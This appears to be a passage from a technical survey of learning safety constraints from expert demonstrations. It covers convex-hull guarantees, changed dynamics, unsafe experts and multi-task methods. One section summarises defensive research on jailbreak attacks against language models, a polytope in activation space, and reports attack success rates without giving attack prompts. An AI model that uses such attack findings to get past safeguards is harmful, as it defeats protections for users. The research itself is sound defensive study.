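The hull's guarantee covers every task, but it only limits the average cost over episodes. In the three-action example, an episode is a single choice with a cost of either 0 or 1. Expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.5, which equals the threshold, but half of its episodes have a cost of 1. In a longer problem with $\gamma=0.9$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can reach 10. A policy with a total cost of 10 in one episode out of 20, and 0 in the others, still meets a threshold of 0.5.

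If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of an episode's total cost reaching $x$ is at most $\xi/x$, where $\xi$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, at most one episode in ten can have a total cost of 5 or more, which may be acceptable for speeding but not for crashes.

A threshold of zero removes the problem if no cost is negative. The total cost of an episode is then never negative, so its average is zero only if the total is zero in every episode (strictly, with probability one). If the features include crashes and no expert ever crashes, the policies in the hull never crash either.

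The zero limit in the game of Kim and colleagues does not protect every episode, because their costs range from −1 to 1 and harmless steps can offset harmful ones. In the three-action example, the costs $(0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ with a limit of zero still allow A half the time. Qadri and colleagues analyse a zero limit on a cost that is 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it, which does protect every episode.

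The total also has to be exactly zero. Suppose that, because of estimation error, a designer can only be sure the discounted total is at most 0.01. With $\gamma=0.9$, a crash at step 50 adds only about 0.005, so a policy that crashes at that step in every episode would pass. Even 200 crash-free trajectories from one driver are consistent with a crash rate of up to 1.5% at 95% confidence.

### When the dynamics change

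Lindner and colleagues state their theorems for a new reward in the same environment. They also test CoCoRL in changed environments, without a theorem to cover this case, but the safety proof extends to it easily. Write $\mathbf{f}_P(\pi)$ for the feature expectations of a policy under dynamics $P$. The experts acted under $P$, and the new policy acts under different dynamics $P'$. If its feature expectations lie in the experts' hull, then

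$$J_j^{P'}(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}_{P'}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}_P(\pi_i^*)\le\xi_j.$$

A cost limit applies to feature totals, regardless of which environment produced them. If the limit allows a driver to be too close to another car in 14% of steps, it allows this in both calm and aggressive traffic.

The features must mean the same thing in both environments, and the real costs, thresholds and discount factor must not change. The discount factor matters because it changes the size of the totals. A steady cost of 0.5 per step adds up to 5 with $\gamma=0.9$ but 50 with $\gamma=0.99$. The starting states may change, since the proof doesn't use them.

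The learner also has to know the new policy's totals in the new environment, which requires either a model of that environment or trial runs. The guarantee covers only the policy the search produces, so the trial runs may be unsafe.

The catch is that there may be no policy in the new environment that reaches the hull. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it can wait or try a door. The door leads to a room, where the agent then stays. During the demonstrations the door sticks 20% of the time, while in the new environment it always opens. Let $w$ and $g$ be the discounted numbers of times the agent waits and tries the door. With $\gamma=0.9$, the flow condition for the hall becomes

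$$0.82\,g+0.1\,w=1\ \text{ if the door sticks},\qquad g+0.1\,w=1\ \text{ if it always opens}.$$

Both equations hold only if $g=0$. If the features include $g$ and $w$, never trying the door is the only behaviour that gives the same totals in both environments. If every expert tries the door at some point, the hull contains no policy that the agent can carry out in the new environment.

Using fewer features can solve this. If safety depends only on the time spent in the room, the agent in the new environment can match any expert's total by waiting a little longer before it opens the door.

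Constraints from the game can have the same difficulty if they describe the backward reachable tube, as in the analysis by Qadri and colleagues. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube is safe under any dynamics, but such a policy may not exist for some machines.

Moving a constraint from a moderately agile car to a sluggish one doesn't lose reward if the sluggish car's controls are a subset of the other car's. This condition holds in Qadri and colleagues' experiments, so they are wrong to conclude that reward is lost. Whenever the sluggish car can stay out of the failure set, the more agile car could do so with the same controls. All the states along the way therefore lie outside the more agile car's tube, and the learned constraint doesn't forbid them.

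One proposal for making constraints less conservative on more agile cars is to learn a separate constraint from each of several machines and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. The result would be closer to the failure set.

### CoCoRL on new goals and new grids

Lindner and colleagues tested these kinds of transfer on the same 10×10 grids as the reward-inference methods, with four constraints on visits to the limited cells. They drew the thresholds at random, redrew them if no policy could satisfy them, and solved every task exactly with a linear program. Each result is an average over 100 random seeds. There were three tests:

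- In the first, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the demonstrations.
- In the second, the goals moved to other cells.
- In the third, the experts acted in a grid where they took a random action 20% of the time, while the learner had to act in one where every move succeeded.

CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three tests, and Lindner and colleagues report that it approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. The methods that infer rewards were unsafe even in the first test. However, an appendix plot for a grid without transfer shows that two of them, Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL, became safe with more demonstrations, though they earned less than the best safe policy. In the same plot, Known Reward IRL earned a high return but stayed unsafe.

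The imitation baseline, which runs whichever demonstrated policy earns the most reward, matched CoCoRL exactly in the first two tests, as expected, but was unsafe in the third.

For example, suppose the constraint lets an agent enter a limited cell in at most 40% of runs, and one attempt in five fails. An expert can then safely try to enter in 50% of runs. An agent that copies this policy in a grid where no attempt fails will enter the cell in 50% of runs, which exceeds the limit. CoCoRL uses the experts' totals, here how often they entered the cell, instead of their action probabilities, so its agent tries to enter in only 40% of runs.

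The third test changed the dynamics in a way that was easy for CoCoRL, because an agent that never slips can act like one that does by choosing a random action 20% of the time. It can therefore visit every cell exactly as often as any expert did. If the change went the other way, from a grid without slips to one with slips, the agent might be unable to reach any point in the hull. For example, if no expert ever entered a limited cell, an agent that slips may be unable to avoid that cell completely.

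The choice of features matters here too. Lindner and colleagues describe the features as totals for each state and action. If these were the actions the agent intended, the problem with the door would return. The flow conditions imply that an agent could match such totals in both grids only by visiting every cell as often as an agent that wanders at random. The good returns suggest that the experiment in effect compared how often each cell was visited, which is enough because the costs depend only on the cell.

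Even with these features, some regret should usually remain in the third test. The best policy in the new grid may be to reach a goal cell and stay there, but the experts kept slipping off, so the hull doesn't contain that policy no matter how many demonstrations there are.

### CoCoRL at the junction

The driving experiments use the simulated four-way junction and the four thresholds from the first section. The demonstrations come from controllers that Lindner and colleagues optimised for different rewards, so they contain no human driving. Each reward favours one of the three exits and adds random preferences about speed and heading. The results are averages over five seeds, with a fixed set of test rewards in each setting.

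Lindner and colleagues again ran three tests. In the first, they kept the same kinds of task and the same traffic. In the second, they inferred the constraints from left and right turns and then rewarded going straight. In the third, they inferred the constraints among defensive drivers, who leave large gaps, and tested the car among aggressive drivers, who leave small ones. This last test changes the dynamics, because the other cars are part of the environment.

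CoCoRL kept violations low in all three settings and earned high returns once it had about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the search sometimes found no controller inside the hull, so the car stood still and earned no return. Lindner and colleagues found that every controller the search did find inside the hull satisfied the real constraints.

Violations are low with few demonstrations partly because some cars never entered the junction, and the designer has to check that standing still remains safe when the traffic changes.

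The reward-inference baseline earned decent returns but was often unsafe. Imitation did better than CoCoRL when nothing changed, because it had perfect copies of the experts' policies and didn't have to search for a controller. It did much worse at going straight, because it had only stored policies for turning. Imitation was unsafe among aggressive drivers, for the same reason as in the grids.

These encouraging results show that a policy in more aggressive traffic can sometimes reach a hull built from calmer traffic. But they come from one junction with five seeds, and the car could go straight only because the designer had already chosen the four features that matter for safety.

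### Tests since 2025

Cho and colleagues tested their learned logical rules in new environments and compared them with the multi-task game. For example, they evaluated one task at tilt angles of 45 and 90 degrees in either direction, with longer episodes of 60 steps. The game can't express these rules, which concern the order of events, so the comparison is good evidence for using logical rules in such cases but little evidence about how well the game transfers an ordinary safety limit.

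*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) cites the convex-hull method as a motivation and applies its geometry to language models. It represents safe text as a polytope in the space of a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes words. If the activations leave the polytope while the model is writing, an algorithm moves them back inside before the next word.

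Chen and colleagues learn the facets by training a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe, whereas CoCoRL computes a convex hull. Computing a hull would take far too long for two of their models, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. The hull theorem doesn't apply to their method, because the polytope can contain points that are not mixtures of safe examples. They acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory.

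They tested whether the polytope also works against unfamiliar attacks, meaning prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. For each model, they trained on 80% of the prompts from three of the most effective attack methods and tested on nine methods. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Without the polytope | With the polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
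| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on a standard test of knowledge hardly changed. However, the averages include the three attack methods used in training, so they don't measure performance on new attacks alone. Ministral-8B also produced incoherent text under many attacks, which may stop an attack without giving the user a useful answer.

The experiment tests new attacks on a fixed model instead of new rewards under a shared constraint. It also depends on unsafe examples, which CoCoRL doesn't need. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on the same polytope. Training keeps the safe examples inside the polytope and pushes each unsafe one across at least one facet, so a designer who has only safe demonstrations could not train it.

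## When demonstrations are unsafe, features are wrong or constraints differ

The guarantees so far assume that the experts were safe, that the learner's features or candidate costs can express the real constraint, and that every expert obeyed the same limits. Real data can violate any of these assumptions. Adding more tasks helped with most of the earlier problems, but it often doesn't help when these assumptions fail, and sometimes it makes things worse.

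### One unsafe expert

Suppose a fifth expert, who ignores the limit and always plays A, joins the four in the three-action example. The true safe set is the triangle of all policies with the corner at A cut off, and the new expert is at that corner. The hull therefore becomes the whole triangle, which is a third larger than the true safe set, and the learner treats every policy as safe. On task 1 it always plays A, at a cost of 1, which is twice the threshold. Its regret is −0.25, because it earns 1 and the best safe policy earns 0.75.

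The proof of Theorem 1 still bounds how far the learner can exceed the threshold. The cost of a policy in the hull is a weighted average of the experts' costs, so it can't exceed the cost of the worst expert. If no expert exceeds the threshold by more than 0.01, neither does the learner.

Safe demonstrations never shrink the hull, so even a thousand of them can't undo the effect of one unsafe demonstration. If 1% of experts are unsafe, the chance that the data includes at least one unsafe demonstration rises from 63% with 100 demonstrations to 87% with 200. The greedy procedure that keeps the hull small doesn't filter out unsafe demonstrations either, because it adds the furthest point first and so tends to pick outliers. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation and leave unsafe ones to future work.

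The game gives the same result as the hull in this example, even though Theorem 3.5 assumes only that the experts satisfy the true constraint on average. The five experts meet that assumption, since they play A 40% of the time on average and the limit is 50%. But the algorithm of Kim and colleagues discards any candidate constraint that even one expert breaks, which here includes the true constraint. The remaining candidates must also allow "always B" and "always C", so they allow everything.

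Discarding only the candidates that the experts break on average would keep the true constraint, but also candidates that are too strict, such as a limit of 40% on A, which forbids what experts 1 and 2 safely did.

The experiments with noisy experts don't show how well the game works when experts are unsafe. In the single-task runs, Kim and colleagues compared the learner's safety with the noisy expert's, not with the limit, so a learner could count as a success by matching an expert who exceeded the limit. In the multi-task maze, the experts had trained with the true constraint and had no added noise.

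*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for a single task with a known reward and predicts a similar failure. If the demonstrations are suboptimal, the method would probably learn a different constraint under which they are optimal. If an expert always plays A on task 1, for example, the demonstrations would be optimal with no constraint.

### Tolerating some unsafe demonstrations

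A single expert mistake can make methods that forbid whole states miss a real constraint. For example, the joint inference of Shah and colleagues considers forbidding only states that no expert visited. If each trajectory has a 1% chance of crossing a certain forbidden tile by mistake, the probability that the learner can no longer identify that tile as forbidden is 18% after 20 trajectories and 87% after 200. More demonstrations therefore remove real constraints as well as false ones.

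A softer likelihood avoids this. Give the tile a feasibility $\phi$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and multiply the probability of every trajectory that crosses it by $\phi$. Suppose a fraction $p$ of trajectories would cross the tile if only the reward mattered, and a smaller fraction $q$ of the demonstrations do cross it. The average log-likelihood then changes by

$$q\log\phi-\log(1-p+p\phi),$$

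which is highest at

$$\phi=\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}.$$

Suppose the reward alone would send 90% of trajectories across the tile. If only 5% of experts cross it, $\phi$ is 0.006, so the tile stays practically forbidden. If 80% of experts cross it, $\phi$ rises to 0.44. The learner can recognise the rule-breakers as exceptions because it accounts for how strongly the reward favours crossing. More tasks therefore help here, provided that their rewards favour the violation and most experts still avoid it.

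This fits the results in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where learned policies broke the constraint more often as the share of unsafe demonstrations grew. A maximum-entropy method with a likelihood of this kind was the most robust, although it too got worse when 80% of the demonstrations were unsafe. An adversarial method and a binary classifier were the most vulnerable. All of these methods are given the reward.

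Without rewards, a designer can still protect the hull by setting an upper limit $m$ on the number of unsafe demonstrations. The learner removes $m$ demonstrations in every possible way, builds a hull from the rest each time, and accepts only policies that lie in all of these hulls:

$$\mathcal{S}_m=\bigcap_{|R|=m}\operatorname{conv}\{\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*) : i\notin R\}.$$

At least one of the hulls contains only safe demonstrations, so every policy in $\mathcal{S}_m$ is safe.

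With the five experts and $m=1$, this set contains the policies that play A at most half the time but at least as often as B and at least as often as C. It is safe but more restrictive than necessary, because a learner rewarded only for C can play C at most half the time. Adding a second copy of each safe expert makes $\mathcal{S}_1$ equal to the true safe set. Repeated demonstrations added nothing to the ordinary hull, but here they show that a corner doesn't come only from one unsafe expert.

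If the number of unsafe experts grows with the data, this works only for corners with more than $m$ experts. The centerpoint theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees that $\mathcal{S}_m$ is nonempty if $m<k/(d+1)$. With four features, this means fewer than one in five demonstrations can be unsafe. But the designer has to know $m$, and trying every way of removing $m$ demonstrations soon takes a lot of computation.

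*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a method that takes a confidence level chosen by the designer and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. The method also reports when there are too few demonstrations to do so. Unsafe demonstrations are a different problem, because more data from the same experts wouldn't fix them.

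### Features that leave out part of the cost

Suppose a driver speeds in 20% of steps, always on an empty road, and is too close to another car in another 20%, always at low speed. The real rule forbids doing both at once, so this driver never breaks it. The learner's features count the steps where the driver speeds and the steps where the driver is too close, but not the steps where both happen.

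A second driver who speeds and tailgates in the same 20% of steps has the same feature totals. This driver is therefore in the hull, even one built from the first driver alone, but breaks the rule in all of those steps. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the real cost isn't a weighted sum of the two features.

More tasks can't help, since further demonstrations only enlarge the hull. Safe demonstrations alone don't reveal the problem, but a designer who knows of one unsafe policy can check whether its feature totals lie in the hull of the safe experts' totals. If they do, the features must be missing something. Here, adding a feature for "both at once" solves the problem.

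Leaving out features also let the simulated car go straight at the junction after demonstrations that only turned. But if the road ahead had a pedestrian crossing with its own rule, the hull's four indicator features wouldn't include it, and the car could break that rule while its behavior stayed inside the hull.

Small errors in the features do only limited harm. Suppose the real cost differs from some weighted sum of the features by at most $\eta$ at each step. The weighted sum can overstate the experts' costs by up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and understate the learner's cost by the same amount, so every policy in the hull satisfies

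$$J(\pi)\le\xi+\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$, the excess is at most 0.2. The bound doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

### A constraint outside the candidate class

The game has a similar weakness when its class of candidate costs does not include the true one. Suppose every candidate gives B and C the same cost, while the real rule limits C to a fifth of the time. On a task with rewards (0, 0.5, 1) for A, B and C, an optimal expert plays C a fifth of the time and B otherwise. A learner that always plays C has the same cost as this expert under every candidate, since neither plays A. The constraint player therefore cannot penalise the learner, and the hindsight gap is zero, even though the learner plays C five times as often as the rule allows.

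The proof of Theorem 3.1 fails where it compares the true cost with the best candidate, because the best candidate can now be far worse than the true cost at distinguishing the learner from the expert. Other tasks don't help in this example, since any candidate that allows the expert must give B and C a cost of at most zero, so it also allows "always C".

If some candidate is within $\eta$ of the true cost at every step, the single-task guarantee still holds, but with a larger error. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the learner's extra cost is at most $\bar\epsilon T+2\eta T$. More rounds of the game reduce the first term but not the second.

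More tasks can sometimes reveal that the class of candidate constraints is badly chosen. If all the candidates are too strict, a varied set of safe experts will eventually violate every one, and the designer will know that something is wrong. This can't happen if the class includes a cost of zero everywhere, because no demonstration can violate it. A neural network is more likely to come close to the true cost, but a richer class needs more tasks and leaves more room for false constraints.

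### Pooling experts who obey different limits

Suppose one group of experts may play A at most half the time and another group at most a fifth of the time. If both groups demonstrate tasks that reward A, the hull includes policies that play A half the time. A new agent from the stricter group could then play A 2.5 times as often as its limit allows. In general, the hull includes the least safe behaviour in the data, and the proof of Theorem 1 bounds the learner's cost by the largest threshold that any expert obeyed.

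The multi-task game does the same, because it must allow what every expert did. The guaranteed-set approach of Chou and colleagues can at least reveal a conflict. Suppose cars may cross a bridge and lorries may not, but both have the same dynamics and want the shortest route. A lorry's detour implies that some cell on the shorter route is unsafe, but the cars' demonstrations mark every cell on that route as safe, so the integer program has no solution.

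Adding tasks from a mixed group only makes the demonstrations more likely to include some from the laxest experts. If the designer knows which group each expert belongs to, they can fix this by building a separate hull for each group, though each hull is then built from fewer demonstrations.

### Sorting the experts by constraint

If the demonstrations aren't labelled by group, the learner can try to infer the groups. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm for this called MMICRL, which requires the reward and the number of expert types as inputs. It estimates how often each type visits each state and action, assigns each trajectory to the type that fits it best, and learns a separate constraint for each type. It then trains a policy for each type, with an extra term that keeps the types'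 behaviour distinct, and repeats the process.

They tested it on simulated robots of two types, one moving forward and one backward, with opposite limits on position. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the constraint, first for one type and then for the other:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, binary classifier | 100 / 67 | 33 / 67 | 62 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
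| One constraint, maximum entropy | 100 / 50 | 0 / 67 | 79 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Sorting by single steps | 25 / 93 | 34 / 37 | 73 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| MMICRL | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 55 / 28 | 31 / 25 |

A single constraint failed for at least one type on every robot. MMICRL removed the violations on two robots, but on the swimmer one type still broke its limit in more than half the runs. The experiments used only three seeds, and many violation rates vary by over 20 percentage points.

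Qiao and colleagues also assigned 20% of the expert trajectories to the wrong type in the first round of training, and the algorithm recovered. This tested recovery from early sorting mistakes but not from unsafe demonstrations, because they assume that the experts never break their own constraints. In a preliminary test with data from German motorways, one type of vehicle had to keep at least 20 metres from the car ahead and the other at least 40. The learned policies always kept the 20-metre gap and mostly kept the 40-metre one.

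The sorting relies on different policies having different occupancy measures. This can show that two experts behave differently, but not why. MMICRL attributes the difference to their constraints because it assumes that all experts share one reward. Shah and colleagues assume the opposite, that the experts share a constraint and differ in their rewards. If one driver turns left and another turns right, MMICRL could infer that each has a rule against the other's turn, even though they just have different destinations.

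Unsafe experts are hard to recognise for the same reason. An expert who always plays A may be breaking the limit of 0.5 or may belong to a group with no limit. The learner cannot tell which from any number of demonstrations of the same behaviour, so the designer needs outside information, such as the type of vehicle or a record of offences.

### Adapting the constraint to each task

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let every task have its own reward, cost function and threshold, with only the dynamics in common. Their algorithm, M-ICRL, learns starting parameters for a reward network and a cost network that it can quickly adjust to a new task. It shifts the reward parameters by one gradient step on the new task's demonstrations, then chooses cost parameters $\eta_i$ for task $i$ by minimising

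$$G_i(\eta_i;\varphi_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\eta_i-\omega\rVert^2.$$

Here $\varphi_i$ are the adjusted reward parameters, $\omega$ are the shared starting parameters for the cost, and $G_i$ measures how well the cost explains the expert's behavior. A very large weight $\lambda$ forces every task to use the same cost function, while a small one lets the cost function differ between tasks.

They trained on 50 tasks and tested on 10, with a single demonstration of each test task. In one experiment a drone had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, both in different places each time. In the others, three simulated robots had to move at a target speed within limits on their posture. The table gives the percentage of violations:

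| Method | Drone | Swimmer | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-ICRL | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| One reward and cost fitted to all training tasks, then adjusted | 11 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| No training tasks | 16 | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| Shared starting point for the reward only | 33 | 35 | 31 | 42 |

In simulation, the drone reached its goal without a collision in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for the method that first fits one reward and cost to all the training tasks. Liu and Zhu also flew the learned policy on a real drone. The results are good evidence that training tasks can help even when their constraints differ. But the differences were moderate (for example, the swimmer's maximum angle varied only between 0.9 and 1.2), and each training task had at least 50 demonstrations.

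More tasks help M-ICRL only if they resemble the new one. For linear rewards and costs, Liu and Zhu prove that the expected difference in cost between the learner and the new expert is at most of the order of

$$\epsilon+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m d(\mu_i,\mu_{\text{new}})+d\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mu_i,\ \mu_{\text{new}}\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the training error, $m$ is the number of training tasks, $\mu_i$ is the share of time that expert $i$ spends in each state and action, and $d$ adds up the absolute differences. The sum in the middle is the average distance from the new task to each training task, and adding tasks of the same kinds doesn't reduce it. Suppose half of the training experts always play B, the other half always play C, and the new expert always plays B. Both distance terms equal 1, although the learner has already seen the new task many times. Variety enlarges the hull of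 Lindner and colleagues, but it weakens this bound.

M-ICRL also needs a demonstration of the new task, whereas the hull and the game need only its reward. At the junction, someone would have to drive straight ahead safely before the learner could adapt its constraint to that route.

Newer methods don't necessarily relax these assumptions. Papadopoulos and Vouros, for example, still require safe demonstrations. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains a learner on many CMDPs and proves that it stays safe on a new one, but doesn't infer constraints from demonstrations. The learner earned more reward than earlier safe methods in grid navigation. The paper leaves new tasks from a different distribution to future work.
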